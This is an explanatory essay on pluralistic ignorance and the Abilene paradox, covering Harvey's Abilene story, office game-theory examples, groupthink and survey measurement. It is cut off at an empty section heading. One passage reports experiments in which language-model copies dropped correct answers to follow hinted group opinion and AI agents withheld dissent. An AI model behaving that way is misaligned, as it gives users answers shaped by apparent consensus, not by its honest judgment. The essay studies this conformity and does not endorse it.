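# Group behavior that no member wants: pluralistic ignorance and the Abilene paradox

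## How can a group do what its members do not want?

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when members of a group misjudge, in the same direction, what the others privately think, feel or do. In the related Abilene paradox, a group makes a decision that contradicts what every member wanted because each member hid that wish. The management scholar Jerry Harvey named it after his story of a family trip to Abilene, Texas, that none of the travelers had wanted. Both ideas bear on why people keep up practices that most of them privately dislike, and why some of them punish whoever stops. Heavy drinking among college students is a much-studied example of such a practice. Psychologists began studying the question in the 1920s, and sociologists, economists and philosophers have since taken it up.

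In one of the early studies, published in 1932, the psychologist Richard Schanck got to know the people of a small town in New York State well enough that they told him what they really thought. *A Study of Pluralistic Ignorance* (Richman, 1973) recounts that Schanck recorded people's private attitudes and how far they complied with the town's norms in public. He also asked how many of their neighbors they believed shared the attitude they showed in public. The answers were often inconsistent. On certain issues, the most outspoken person was a Mrs. Salt, the minister's daughter, and people who heard her often took her opinions for the town's, although only a minority held them.

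Schanck had separately measured three things that people conflate in ordinary talk about "what the group wants". A private preference is what a member would choose or approve of if nobody were watching and no penalty followed. A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe or want. Compliance is behaving as a norm requires, whatever one privately thinks of it.

A small study by the psychologist Theodore Newcomb, which Richman also describes, shows how quickly people can come to misjudge what others in their group want. Newcomb housed 17 transfer students, all strangers, in one building at the University of Michigan. After two days he asked them how far a person should try to become close friends with others. Eleven gave somewhat standoffish answers, but only four of those eleven thought most of the house would do the same. The error disappeared as the students talked more.

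The word "norm" also has two senses. A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what members think the group approves or disapproves of. People tend to infer the injunctive norm from the descriptive one, so a townsman who kept quiet while Mrs. Salt gave her opinions gave his neighbors one more reason to think that the town agreed with her. A norm that most members privately oppose is an unpopular norm, no matter how many of them comply.

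### Where the idea came from

In *Social Psychology* (1924), Floyd Allport tried to explain group behavior without assuming that a group has a mind of its own. He argued that public opinion exists only in individual minds, and that each person can only guess at the general consensus. People assume that everyone holds a conviction, then support it strongly in order to agree with everyone. Allport called this the illusion of universality. He thought the press exploited it, since an editor who pretends to report the public's view can end up creating it.

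One of Allport's examples was Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol that the United States had recently adopted. He believed that a substantial majority had wanted some restriction on drink. Agitators with more extreme aims used that sentiment, and voters and legislators found it hard to vote against what they took to be the opinion of nearly all morally minded citizens. Allport offered this as an interpretation, without survey figures.

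The phrase "pluralistic ignorance" first appeared in *Students' Attitudes* (1931), by Daniel Katz and his teacher Allport, which reports a 1926 survey of students at Syracuse University. Writers commonly cite the 1924 book instead, as the social psychologist Miller (2023) points out in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*. Katz and Allport used the phrase more loosely than it is used now. They observed that people support their own attitudes with the belief that most of their group shares them, and that this works best where people know least about what others actually feel. They called that lack of knowledge "pluralistic ignorance". Today, Miller explains, the phrase means that a group is confidently wrong about itself rather than unsure.

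Researchers still use the term "pluralistic ignorance" in different ways. Halbesleben and Buckley (2004), in *Pluralistic ignorance*, define it as a mistake that an individual makes in comparing himself or herself with others. Miller holds that only groups can be pluralistically ignorant, because the misperception has to be collective. Miller's definition is more useful for explaining a group's practice, because a single newcomer who misjudges the others does not change what the group does.

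The best-known finding from the Syracuse survey concerns fraternities, the students' private residential clubs. In Miller's retelling, most White fraternity members did not personally object to admitting racial minorities, but voted to exclude them because they wrongly believed that most other members objected. This account fits poorly with Katz and Allport's closing chapter, where they reported that no more than 5 percent of the students were willing to admit Black students to close social relationships such as a shared fraternity or rooming house. Students often attributed the exclusion to public opinion and their group's reputation rather than to their own feelings. Katz and Allport suspected that many of them were projecting their own motive onto the group, and treated the appeal to public opinion as a possible rationalization, though they called their interpretations "somewhat hypothetical".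 Students could have said "I don't mind, but the others would" whether or not they privately wanted to exclude people, so the remark can't show which view was more common in the fraternities.

### Ten people who stay late

Even when the dislike is sincere, it does not explain why a practice lasts. Suppose ten colleagues all stay at the office until eight every evening. For each of them, staying scores −2 on an arbitrary scale where going home on time without consequences scores 0. Why does nobody leave on time?

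Perhaps they misjudge one another. Suppose a worker who stays loses 2 points, and one who goes home loses 5 points multiplied by the share of the office that the worker expects to disapprove. If everyone believes that 80 percent would disapprove, each expects to lose 5 × 0.8 = 4 points by leaving, so all ten stay. But only 20 percent would actually disapprove. Those people can dislike the late evenings themselves and still resent a colleague who skips them. A worker who learns the true share expects to lose only 5 × 0.2 = 1 point by leaving, and goes home whatever the others do. The tipping point is a belief that 40 percent would disapprove, at which a worker loses the same by leaving as by staying. Formal models of the subject often include a threshold like this. *The evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (2024) describes earlier models in which agents hide their real opinions once the pressure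 to conform passes a certain level.

Nobody in this office has reasoned badly. Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen (2014) argue in *On the rationality of pluralistic ignorance* that pluralistic ignorance can arise among perfectly rational people, and staying is the sensible choice for anyone who believes the 80 percent figure. But the figure is wrong, which also means that the office only looks stable. In an equilibrium, no member gains by changing behavior alone, and here any of the ten could leave tonight and end up a point better off.

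Suppose instead that the people who stay late settle the next day's work among themselves, so that anyone who goes home loses 5 times the share of the others who stay. The penalty now depends on what colleagues do, not on whether they approve. If all nine others stay, a worker loses 5 by leaving and 2 by staying, so everyone stays. If all nine go home, a worker loses nothing by leaving, so everyone leaves. Both outcomes are equilibria, even when every worker knows exactly how much the others hate the evenings. A coordination failure is an equilibrium that all the members would leave for another one if they could move together.

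At least seven of the ten would have to leave together for going home to be better than staying. If six leave, each still faces four colleagues who stay, and loses 5 × 4/9, or about 2.2 points, which is worse than staying. With seven, the loss falls to about 1.7 points. The last three would then also do better to leave.

The third possibility is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the manager notices who stays. Each worker who stays gains 1 point in the manager's favor, after allowing for the tedium, and makes each of the nine others look worse by 0.5. If all ten stay, each ends at 1 − 9 × 0.5 = −3.5. If all go home, each ends at zero. But a worwho goes home alone ends at −4.5. Each worker is therefore 1 point better off staying, whatever the others do, which is not true in the office with the coordination failure. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by informing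 on the other, whether or not the other informs too.

| What one worker ends up with | All ten stay | This worker alone goes home | All ten go home | This worker alone stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | −2 | −1 (expects −4) | −1 | −2 |
| Coordination failure | −2 | −5 | 0 | −2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −3.5 | −4.5 | 0 | +1 |

What it takes to stop depends on the last column. In a coordination failure, workers who agree to go home at six will keep the agreement, because anyone who stays on alone gives up the evening for no benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same agreement breaks down because each worker gains by staying after the rest have gone. That office needs a rule with a penalty of more than 1 point for staying. Where workers have misperceived what the others want, they need only learn the correct figure and can stop without an agreement or a rule.

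In all three offices, ten people are still working at eight o'clock, and all ten would say in an anonymous survey that they would like the late evenings to end. The fact that people take part in something they privately dislike therefore does not show that they misperceive what others want, though writers on the subject often treat it as if it did. According to Miller, the typical study claims that pluralistic ignorance plays a role in some important behavior, but does not always support the claim with evidence. Miller adds that people are on the whole very good at estimating how common beliefs and actions are, which is a reason not to assume misperception by default.

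A better test is to tell people the truth and watch. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a paper on populations of AI agents, reviews the research on humans and takes the rapid change that follows such disclosures as confirmation that misperception was holding the behavior in place. Prohibition is the classic case. Its supporters had tried to suppress straw polls, Katz and Schanck wrote in 1938, and once somebody made an objective check it "collapsed like a punctured balloon". I would not lean on that case too heavily, though, 

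because a published poll does two jobs at once. It corrects what each reader believes about the others, and it gives everybody the same moment at which to move, which is what people stuck in a coordination failure lack.

Disclosure can also fail when members really do misjudge one another. Miller gives the example of White American parents in the 1950s who privately found it acceptable for their children to play with Black children but wrongly thought that most other White parents did not. Learning the truth might not have changed what they did if even a minority of neighbors would still have disapproved. In the office example, this amounts to raising the multiplier from 5 to 15. The true share of 20 percent then produces a penalty of 3 points, and even a perfectly informed worker stays at the desk. Hansen also uses formal logic to show that pluralistic ignorance can persist after members'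 beliefs become public.

The mechanisms also combine in real cases. Bjerring and colleagues note that people may voice views they do not hold because they are playing a coordination game, in which they do better by matching the group than by acting on a private belief. Their public statements then mislead everyone else about their views, so the coordination problem leads to a misperception.

### When only most members object

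All ten people in the office dislike the practice. Such unanimity is the extreme case, and it is more common in stories than in life. In Hans Christian Andersen's tale of the emperor's new clothes, everyone in the crowd can see that the emperor is naked. Bjerring and colleagues roughly define pluralistic ignorance as a situation in which all members of a group share an attitude, all act against it, and all wrongly believe that everyone else holds a conflicting one. They also quote a looser definition from the sociologists Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy, which requires only that a majority privately rejects a norm and wrongly assumes that most others accept it. The looser definition fits the evidence better, since six of Newcomb's 17 students did not give the standoffish answer and Mrs. Salt presumably meant what she said.

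A few sincere supporters can make leaving a bad choice even for a majority that leaves together. Suppose four of the ten workers enjoy the late evenings and always stay, in the version where those who stay decide the next day's work. If the other six all leave together, each still loses about 2.2 points for leaving and would have done better to stay. If only three enjoy the evenings, the seven who object gain by leaving together. Ending the practice would not suit everyone in either office, so the strict definition of a coordination failure no longer applies. Whether the group "wants" the late evenings then depends on which account of group preference one accepts.

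People can also dislike a practice and still prefer, all things considered, to keep it. Suppose a worker rates the tedium of the evenings at minus 2 and the reputation they earn for the team at plus 3. That worker would complain about the evenings sincerely and vote to keep them in a secret ballot. Some of the Syracuse fraternity members may have been in this position. Katz and Allport found that students who saw their fraternity as a real entity beyond its members were more likely to say they excluded people for the sake of its traditions and reputation, and not out of personal prejudice. If they meant it, and cared more about the reputation than about who lived in the house, they preferred exclusion, which a poll of their personal feelings would have missed. But if the reputation was never at risk, because outsiders cared less than the members supposed, that preference was based on a mistake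 about other people.

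## What does the Abilene story show?

The four people in Jerry Harvey's story also acted on a mistake about other people. In *The Abilene Paradox*, Harvey (1974) recalled a July Sunday with his wife's parents in Coleman, Texas. It was 104 degrees and the wind was blowing dust through the house, but the family had a fan, cold lemonade and dominoes, and Harvey was enjoying himself. Then his father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner at a cafeteria.

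Harvey thought of the heat, the dust storm and the Buick, which had no air conditioning. But his wife said it sounded like a great idea and asked him what he thought. He decided he was out of step with the others, so he said it sounded good to him and that he hoped her mother wanted to go. His mother-in-law said of course she did, since she hadn't been to Abilene in a long time.

Four hours later they were home, dusty and exhausted after a bad meal. After a silence, Harvey said it had been a great trip. His mother-in-law answered that she would rather have stayed home, and had gone only because the other three were so enthusiastic. Harvey protested that he had gone to satisfy the rest of them. His wife had gone to be sociable and keep the others happy. His father-in-law had not wanted to go either. He had thought his visitors might be bored, but he would have preferred to play more dominoes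 and eat the leftovers in the icebox.

All four wrongly thought the others wanted to go, but they had different evidence for it. The father-in-law was guessing, because nobody had yet said anything about a trip. Harvey's wife had heard one person speak in favor of it, Harvey had heard two, and his mother-in-law had heard three. Each polite answer gave the next speaker more reason to make the same mistake.

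### Did they do the opposite of what they wanted?

Harvey wrote that the family had done "just the opposite of what we wanted to do". That is true of the trip as it turned out, but not of the trip each person expected. Suppose staying at home is worth 0, and each person dislikes the trip by 2 points but gains 1 point for every companion who enjoys it. Someone who believes that all three companions will enjoy the trip values it at −2 + 3 = +1, so it makes sense for them to go. In fact nobody enjoys it, so the trip is worth −2 to each of them.

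On these numbers, each person cared more about pleasing the other three than about avoiding the drive. Agreeing to go was therefore consistent with their preferences, even though it led to the opposite of the outcome they wanted. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand groups, similarly uses the story as an example of reasonable individual choices that add up to a bad result.

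A secret ballot on "Shall we go?" would not have prevented the trip. All four would have voted yes, because each would have gone for the others' sake even with nobody watching. Each of them privately preferred to go in that sense, but this was not an informed preference, meaning what someone would prefer after relevant false beliefs were corrected. It would have been more useful to ask "Would you enjoy it yourself?", because all four would have answered no.

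Two honest admissions would have been enough to stop the trip. If Harvey had said he would rather stay, each of the others would have expected only two happy companions, making the trip worth −2 + 2 = 0 to them. If his wife had then said the same, the trip would have been worth −1 to each of her parents and 0 to Harvey and herself, so nobody would have been in favor.

Kindness explains the trip only if people care enough about each other's happiness. If each happy companion were worth only half a point, the trip would be worth −0.5 even with the same false belief, and the family would need another reason to go. Harvey thought that in organizations this other reason was fear.

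### From the family to the boardroom

Harvey claimed that organizations frequently act against what they really want, and that their inability to manage agreement, rather than conflict, was the most pressing issue they faced. He listed six symptoms:

1. Members privately agree about the situation they are in.
2. They privately agree about what would deal with it.
3. They fail to tell one another so, and often say the reverse.
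4. On that false information, the group decides to do something its members do not want.
5. Members become frustrated, form circles of trusted friends, and blame the boss or one another.
6. If nobody deals with the underlying failure, the cycle repeats with greater intensity.

Harvey wrote that his family showed all six, and then conceded that it never reached the last.

Harvey's main business case is a small industrial company he calls Ozyx, which had put a sizable part of its research budget into one project. The president, the vice president for research and the research manager each told a consultant in private that the project would fail because the necessary technology did not exist. Each also thought continuing could ruin the company, but none had told the others. The president worried about bad press and about the vice president, who had an ulcer and had staked his reputation on the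 project. The vice president expected the president to fire him if he questioned it. The research manager wrote ambiguous progress reports that his superiors could read as they liked. At the budget meeting, all of them praised the project and voted to fund it for another year. They admitted their doubts about eight months later, when it was nearly too late. The company missed a payroll and went through two years of cuts.

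A secret ballot probably would have stopped this project, since the vice president went along to protect his job, not as a favor to the president. His fear also rested on a mistake, because the president privately expected the project to fail and so had much less reason to fire him for predicting it. Cancelling would have brought bad press even if all three had known what the others thought.

Harvey's other case is Watergate, the scandal that grew out of a plan to bug the Democratic Party's offices in Washington. Herbert Porter, a member of President Nixon's staff, told Senate investigators that he had qualms about the campaign's dirty tricks but "kind of drifted along" because he was afraid of not seeming like a team player. Jeb Magruder testified that he thought he and his colleagues John Dean and John Mitchell were all appalled by the proposal that included the bugging. He believed any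 of them could have had it cancelled by fighting it vigorously.

This evidence does not fully support Harvey's reading. Magruder also testified that they thought the information could be useful, and that Mitchell then approved the plan. People who dislike a method but want its results may not be acting against their wishes when they agree to it. The participants were also explaining themselves to a Senate inquiry after the plan had failed, when appearing reluctant helped them. Harvey himself noted that he had not heard the private conversations, and he offered the Abilene explanation only as a possibility.

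### Why does nobody speak up?

Harvey's explanation has five parts, starting with what he calls action anxiety. People in these organizations know what needs doing, but the thought of doing it makes them intensely anxious. The anxiety comes from negative fantasies, such as losing their jobs or being branded disloyal, which also give them an excuse for doing nothing.

People's fears about speaking up also have some basis in real risk, since organizations do sometimes get rid of people who object. Harvey's question was how likely that is. He thought people avoid even a small risk because of an underlying fear of separation from others. Finally, they reverse risk and certainty. By keeping quiet to avoid a possible separation, they make one almost inevitable. The project fails, some people lose their jobs, and the rest blame one another.

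The last step is a claim about probabilities, and Harvey gives no figures for either side. Silence can be sensible even for someone who judges the odds correctly, because a manager who objects bears the risk alone, while the whole company shares the losses if a project fails. The explanation also fits the family poorly. Harvey's mother-in-law did complain of pressure, but the reasons the four gave were mostly about pleasing one another.

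Harvey went further and argued that much of what feels like pressure to conform is mismanaged agreement. His example is the sheriff in a Western who holds off a lynch mob with one pistol. He suggested that an anonymous poll of the mob would probably find that few wanted a hanging and that each thought the others did. This is a good hypothesis, but the scene is fictional and so isn't evidence for it.

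### Harvey's remedy and two replies

Harvey's remedy is for someone, of any rank, to call the key people together. That person admits to having misled the others, says what he or she really thinks of the project, and then asks where everyone else stands. Harvey wanted this done in a group because talking to people separately would continue the collusion. If the others agree, the problem may be over almost at once, but if they don't, the meeting will expose a real conflict and the person who called it may be fired.

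Having someone be the first to say what they really want matters more than holding a meeting. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes virtual bargaining, in which people settle on a plan by imagining what they would agree to if they discussed it. When they are wrong about one another's wishes, they can settle on a plan that nobody likes. An actual discussion may produce the same plan, as it did in Harvey's family, because people shape what they say to fit the consensus they expect.

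Harvey offered an eight-item survey for deciding whether a meeting is needed. If the organization has conflict, which is the first item, and members also blame the boss, soften their views in meetings and complain to friends afterwards, he diagnosed a trip to Abilene. But people also behave this way when they really disagree with a domineering boss, and no item directly compares what the members privately want. The survey could also miss a committee that seems as cheerful as the one at Ozyx, because Harvey took an absence of conflict to mean that the organization was probably not in Abilene.

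His standard for success is just as loose. He quotes one person who spoke up and was promoted, and another who was fired and called it the greatest day of his life, and he presents both as successes.

Rosabeth Moss Kanter, one of two management scholars who wrote commentaries for the 1988 reprint of Harvey's article, divided the paradox into a problem of data, because members misjudge what others think, and a problem of risk, because they are unwilling to say what they think. To address the data problem, Kanter recommended framing decisions as debates between alternatives, giving members turns as devil's advocate, and letting staff post anonymous comments on shared computer terminals. To address the risk problem, Kanter recommended that managers reward people who object and give them enough job security to do it. Kanter also wanted checkpoints along the way, because a group may start on a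 plan before anyone understands the consequences or holds a strong opinion. When that happens, the members have no hidden agreement for Harvey's meeting to uncover.

Harvey had said that getting a group out of such a situation was not especially the boss's job, but Arthur Elliott Carlisle thought that a climate in which people fear to disagree is a failure of management, and that senior managers must correct it by example. This seems right at Ozyx, since the vice president was afraid of being fired and the president could have reassured him. Carlisle also found an earlier version of the story in C. S. Lewis's *The Screwtape Letters*, where people deciding whether to have tea in the house or in the garden argue for what they suppose the others want, until nobody gets any tea.

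### Abilene and groupthink

The best-known rival explanation is groupthink, a term that the psychologist Irving Janis popularized with a study of the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. According to the review *Making better decisions in groups*, writers have used the term in many ways, but usually mean that members lose their independence and behave like a single person. In groupthink, members are drawn toward agreement on a poor decision and come to believe in it, whereas in the Abilene paradox they go along with a decision while still disliking what it involves.

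Groupthink would change the −2 in the trip's arithmetic, because the family would talk itself into looking forward to the cafeteria. If someone asked them privately, all four would say they expected to enjoy it. Telling them what the others thought would then make matters worse by confirming that everyone agreed. To change their minds, they would need someone outside the family to point out drawbacks such as the dust storm.

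O'Reilly's *Decision-Making Pitfall 3*, an extract from a management textbook, distinguishes the two ideas and calls the Abilene paradox basically a form of pluralistic ignorance. Kanter's account is more exact, because members can misjudge one another without making a decision together.

Groupthink and the Abilene paradox are hard to tell apart afterwards, since both can end in a unanimous vote. Harvey said he would reclassify many of Janis's cases as mismanaged agreement. Watergate has been used as an example of both, and Aldag and Fuller, in a critical review of the groupthink model, list the cover-up among the fiascos that people have blamed on groupthink. Groupthink is also not much better established than the Abilene paradox. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, studied 30 teams facing impending crises and found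 that groupthink symptoms fell into two clusters, one associated with better team performance and the other not significantly related to it.

### How good is the evidence?

In an epilogue to the reprint of his article, Harvey wrote that he "cannot prove scientifically" that the paradox occurs. He admitted that his in-laws might really have wanted to go and changed their stories after a miserable trip. He could vouch only for his own private wish. He first told the story in a 1971 talk, having thought of it two hours earlier while looking for an example. Readers later sent him many accounts of weddings, divorces and church buildings that nobody had wanted, but people looking back on a bad decision have the same reason as his in-laws to misremember what they wanted.

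Interviews after the event share this weakness. Vincent Bagire (2010) interviewed 68 employees of a Ugandan business school whose staff association had voted to support a lawsuit against the education ministry. Most said they had never considered the lawsuit a solution but had thought that others strongly supported it.

A better test records what each member thinks before anyone speaks. Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Consensus*, did this with groups of four copies of a language model. They gave the groups 480 scenarios, such as whether a bank should approve a suspicious transfer. Each copy first decided alone. It then read comments that hinted at what the group thought, made a public decision, and estimated what the others had privately decided. All nine models were less accurate in public than in private. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy fell the most, from 77.0 to 29.2 percent.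 In 47.3 percent of its scenarios, at least three of the four copies were right in private and at most one was right in public.

This resembles the Abilene story, except that the researchers had scripted the comments, so the copies never misled one another. The questions also had correct answers, unlike the choice between dominoes and a cafeteria. The results give little support to the idea that false beliefs about the others caused the models to switch answers. Qwen-2.5-7B misjudged the other copies' private majority view least often of the nine models, in 55.6 percent of cases, yet it most often dropped a correct answer for the one hinted at. Gemini-3.5-Flash misjudged it most often, in 77.1 percent of cases, but switched about a quarter as often as Qwen. Some models may have switched because they found the comments persuasive.

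*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) comes closer to real concealment. Each AI agent held different documents and chose what to share and whether to publish its private answer. Discussion helped less when agents withheld dissent. Their silence kept information about the right answer from the group, as silence did at Ozyx.

The nearest laboratory parallel in people is a study of ordinary conversation, though the researchers were not testing Harvey's idea. Harvard Gazette's *Know why conversations either seem too short or too long?* (2021) describes how 252 strangers talked in pairs for up to 45 minutes. In about 46 percent of the conversations, both people said afterwards that they had wanted to stop sooner. The researchers attributed the mismatches to politeness and to ignorance of what the other person wanted. Participants' guesses about their partner's preferred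 length were off by about 64 percent. In another 10 percent of conversations, both people had wanted to go on longer, so people also sometimes stop too early. *Do Conversations End When People Want Them To?*, a summary on the website of the lead researcher, Adam Mastroianni, calls these conversations coordination games that both sides typically lose. But when both people want to leave, a misperception keeps them talking, and either could end the conversation by saying so, to the other's relief.

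Outsiders seem to recognize the pattern easily. Participants in a 2025 experiment, *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, expected people who spoke after a popular first speaker to vote publicly against their private beliefs. They did not expect this when the first speaker was anonymous. The experiment measured only observers' predictions, so it doesn't show how groups actually behave.

The most direct experiment on Harvey's idea suggests that kindness explains the family trip better than fear does. Flores, Mannahan and Sohn (2023) ran it online with more than 600 participants and reported it in *The Abilene Paradox: The Curse of Caring Too Much*. Participants who cared more about how their choices affected others were more likely to end up in an Abilene paradox, especially if they were not the first to speak.

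## How does a group misjudge its own members, and how is the error measured?

Miller's *A century of pluralistic ignorance* traces a group's misjudgments of its own members to two causes. In a large group, people see only some of the members, who are often untypical. People in Schanck's town misjudged their quieter neighbors because Mrs. Salt did so much of the talking. In a small group, people can watch everyone, but they hide what they think, and each person takes the others' behavior at face value. Harvey's family misjudged one another in this way during a game of dominoes, though each of them could hear everything the others said.

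### Seeing the wrong people

The people who stand out in a group are often those who hold its distinctive values most strongly. Prison researchers found that guards and inmates each thought they had more sympathy for the other side than their peers did. The most hardline guards and inmates were also likely to see themselves as spokesmen for the rest. At Vassar, a college with a liberal ethos, Korte found in 1972 that students overestimated how liberal their peers were. Korte attributed this to a vocal minority of very liberal students and faculty. Members can therefore think their group is more liberal or more conservative than it is, depending on what the group stands for.

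People also exaggerate their support for the official view when they are on duty. Packard and Willower found that few schoolteachers favored strict, distrustful control of pupils, but most thought that most of their colleagues did. The teachers apparently felt they had to present a united front, and then mistook one another's public support for sincere belief.

Kitts (2003), in *Egocentric Bias or Information Management?*, studied five vegetarian housing cooperatives, where members who broke the norms hid it from all but people they trusted. Members generally overestimated support for the norms, and their estimates depended on their ties to other members. Kitts compared two explanations for the error, that members concealed their violations and that people project their own preferences onto everyone else. The evidence did not support the second. According to Miller, Kitts attributed some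 of the error in one vegetarian dormitory to a single conspicuous resident, a "vegan fascist".

The same thing can happen to a whole country. The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman argued in the 1970s and 1980s that white Americans had become less prejudiced without noticing that other white Americans were changing too. Only a minority favored strict segregation, but people often guessed it was at least twice its real size. Tolerant and intolerant white people both thought intolerance was more common than it was. As a result, according to Miller, people acquiesced to segregation they no longer supported.

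Climate policy is a more recent example. About 67 percent of Americans support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, but when Sparkman and colleagues surveyed 6,119 people in a study published in 2022, the average guess was 37 percent. Across the policies in the survey, 80 to 90 percent of Americans underestimated public support. Republicans and regular Fox News viewers were furthest off, but the average error exceeded 20 percentage points in every demographic group, including Democrats.

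An obvious explanation is that people mostly know others who think as they do, a tendency called homophily. Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?*, built models in which each person estimates national support from the views of the people they know. In a large network of one kind, the average estimates come to:

- supporters' estimate = *fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*)
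- opponents' estimate = *fb* / (*fb* + (1 − *f*)*c*)

Here *f* is the true share of supporters. The other letters are the chances that two people know each other's views: *a* for two supporters, *b* for a supporter and an opponent, and *c* for two opponents.

If *f* is two-thirds and people on the same side are twice as likely to know each other's views, with *a* and *c* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.3, supporters estimate 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent, and opponents estimate 0.2/0.4, or 50 percent. The average over everyone is 70 percent, slightly too high. Homophily explains why opponents guess low, but it makes supporters guess high rather than low. For supporters to guess 40 percent, *a* would have to fall to 0.1, making a supporter three times as likely to know a given opponent's views as a given fellow supporter's. Landgren and colleagues consider such a lopsided pattern unrealistic.

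Their models came much closer to the survey results when they added media that overrepresent critics of climate policy. But the real media may not do this. An earlier study by Landgren and others found that television coverage of climate policy was overwhelmingly positive on CNN and overwhelmingly critical on Fox News, with no clear tilt overall. It is still unclear why Americans who support these policies think they are in a minority.

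### Taking a pose for the truth

*When Social Comparison Goes Awry* (Miller and McFarland, 2024) describes a professor who pauses in a complex lecture to ask for questions. The confused students try to look composed while watching their classmates. No one raises a hand, and each student takes the others' silence to mean that they understood.

In 1987 the same two psychologists produced this error experimentally by giving people a confusing assignment and the chance to ask the experimenter for help. Miller reports that confused participants who didn't ask admitted they were afraid of embarrassment, but thought the others hadn't asked because they weren't confused. This is one of the few experiments in which researchers deliberately created pluralistic ignorance. Researchers usually come across it in a group and offer it as an explanation afterwards.

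People who know that they are pretending may assume that nobody else is because they don't realize how well they pretend. They can feel their own confusion but see only how others look, and they tend to think their feelings show more than they do. In a 1998 study by Gilovich and colleagues, people who tried to hide that they were drinking something disgusting thought they were hiding it less well than they were. A student who believes that his own confusion is visible, and sees none on anyone else's face, will conclude that he is the only one confused. The same illusion affects people who drop hints. Someone who wants to object to a sexist joke without making a scene may give a thin smile and believe that everyone understood the objection.

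People can also recognize that they are all acting the same way and still misread the reason. They feel their own fear of embarrassment but not anyone else's, so they come to think it affects them more than it affects others. Shelton and Richeson found this pattern in 2005 among Black and White students who wanted more contact with each other. Both groups said they held back for fear of rejection, and both thought the other group held back because it wasn't interested.

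Philosophers disagree about whether this mistake is reasonable. Bjerring and colleagues argue that what a confused student sees her classmates doing can outweigh the fact that she is pretending to understand. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* replies that her pretense casts doubt on that evidence, so the two should not be weighed against each other. A shopper who sees a red table and then learns that a red light is shining on it should stop relying on how the table looks. Similarly, an adviser to a murderous dictator should give no weight to the other advisers' applause, because they would applaud in any case. The classroom is less clear-cut, because some students would accept a little embarrassment to learn. Even so, the paper concludes that a confused student should suspend judgment about the others. This seems right, though a student who suspended judgment might still not raise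 a hand.

The two causes often occur in sequence. People mistake a loud minority for the majority, the real majority starts conforming to it, and then even a representative sample is misleading. Miller notes that meeting more people helps when the problem is an unrepresentative sample but may worsen the error when everyone is hiding their views. Newcomb's transfer students corrected their error by talking, which suggests that they had seen too little of one another, not that they had been hiding their views.

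### Computing the gap

The usual survey asks people what they think and what they think the others think. For example, five workers might rate the late evenings at their office from 0 (hate them) to 10 (love them), and then each guess the average rating of the other four.

| Worker | Own rating | Guess at the others' average | Real average of the others | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
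| B | 2 | 5 | 3.25 | +1.75 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 2.75 | +4.25 |
| E | 5 | 7 | 2.5 | +4.5 |
| Average | 3 | 6 | 3 | +3 |

The workers rate the evenings at 3 on average and guess 6, so the gap is 3 points. All five err in the same direction, which makes this pluralistic ignorance.

The table also shows a false consensus effect, the tendency to think that one's own view is more common than people with other views think it is. Ross, Greene and House ran four studies of the effect in the 1970s and named it in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. Researchers look for it in the correlation between people's own answers and their guesses about others. The correlation here is 0.95, which means that workers who like the evenings more also tend to guess that the others like the evenings more. Both errors can occur together because the gap depends on the average guess, while false consensus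 depends on how guesses vary with people's own answers. If every worker's guess fell by 3 points, the gap would disappear and the correlation would stay at 0.95. If all five workers guessed 6, the gap would stay and the false consensus would disappear.

Worker A, who dislikes the evenings most, makes the smallest error, because projecting that dislike onto the others happens to bring A's guess closer to the truth. Leviston and colleagues found both errors in Australian opinion about climate change. *Misperceived Norms About Diversity and Inclusion* (Isenberg, 2023) recounts that Australians generally overestimated how many people doubted that the climate was changing, and that people in each camp thought their own view was more common than people in the other camps thought it was.

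A correlation of this kind is not always a mistake. A new employee who knows only her own opinion has one piece of evidence about the office, and she should use it. But people keep relying on their own opinion even when they have better evidence, which suggests bias. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, had people estimate how many others would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality test. Participants continued to favor their own answers even after the researchers had warned them about the bias and told them how many people really agreed.

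### When people misreport themselves

The gap of 3 points in the office is only as good as the workers' own ratings. Perhaps they really rate the evenings at 6, but say 3 because nobody likes to admit preferring the office to home. Their guess of 6 would then be exactly right. In general:

measured gap = (average guess − true average) + (true average − reported average)

Only the first bracket is pluralistic ignorance. The second is misreporting, and the survey yields just the sum.

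Surveys by psychology students at Reed College show how much underreporting can inflate the measured error. In 2015, according to Reed College's *Moral and Legal Issues*, students scored their own cheating over the past year at 0.94 on average and that of most other students at 1.86. For stealing food from the campus caterer, the averages were 1.69 and 3.54. Both differences were statistically significant. But if students' true scores were twice what they admitted, the real averages would be 1.88 and 3.38, and nearly all of the apparent error would disappear. The published scale starts at 1, so an average of 0.94 should be impossible.

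The segregation surveys and the Syracuse fraternity survey have the same weakness. A white respondent who favored segregation, for example, might not have said so to an interviewer. Misreporting can also hide a real error. Workers who suspect that the manager will read their answers may rate the evenings at 5 when their true rating is 3, which cuts the measured gap from 3 points to 1.

Making a survey anonymous should therefore shrink the gap where people had been making themselves look good, and widen it where they had been afraid to dissent. Anonymity does not correct for self-deception. *Reframing the Attitude-Behavior Debate*, a 1995 thesis on vegetarian student cooperatives, raises a deeper problem by treating attitudes as something that can vary between situations, including when people answer a survey. A resident may sincerely oppose meat at the house dinner and sincerely want a burger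 at midnight, in which case no single number correctly measures the resident's private preference.

Indirect questions give respondents more protection. In a list experiment, researchers give half of a large workforce three harmless statements and ask only how many are true. The other half get the same three plus "I enjoy the late evenings". If the first half average 1.4 and the second half 1.7, about 30 percent enjoy the evenings, though no individual has admitted it. If only 10 percent had said so when asked directly, the direct survey would have overstated how common private dislike was by 20 percentage points. The list experiment's estimate is less precise, and it does not show what any particular person thinks.

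### When the guesses are poor

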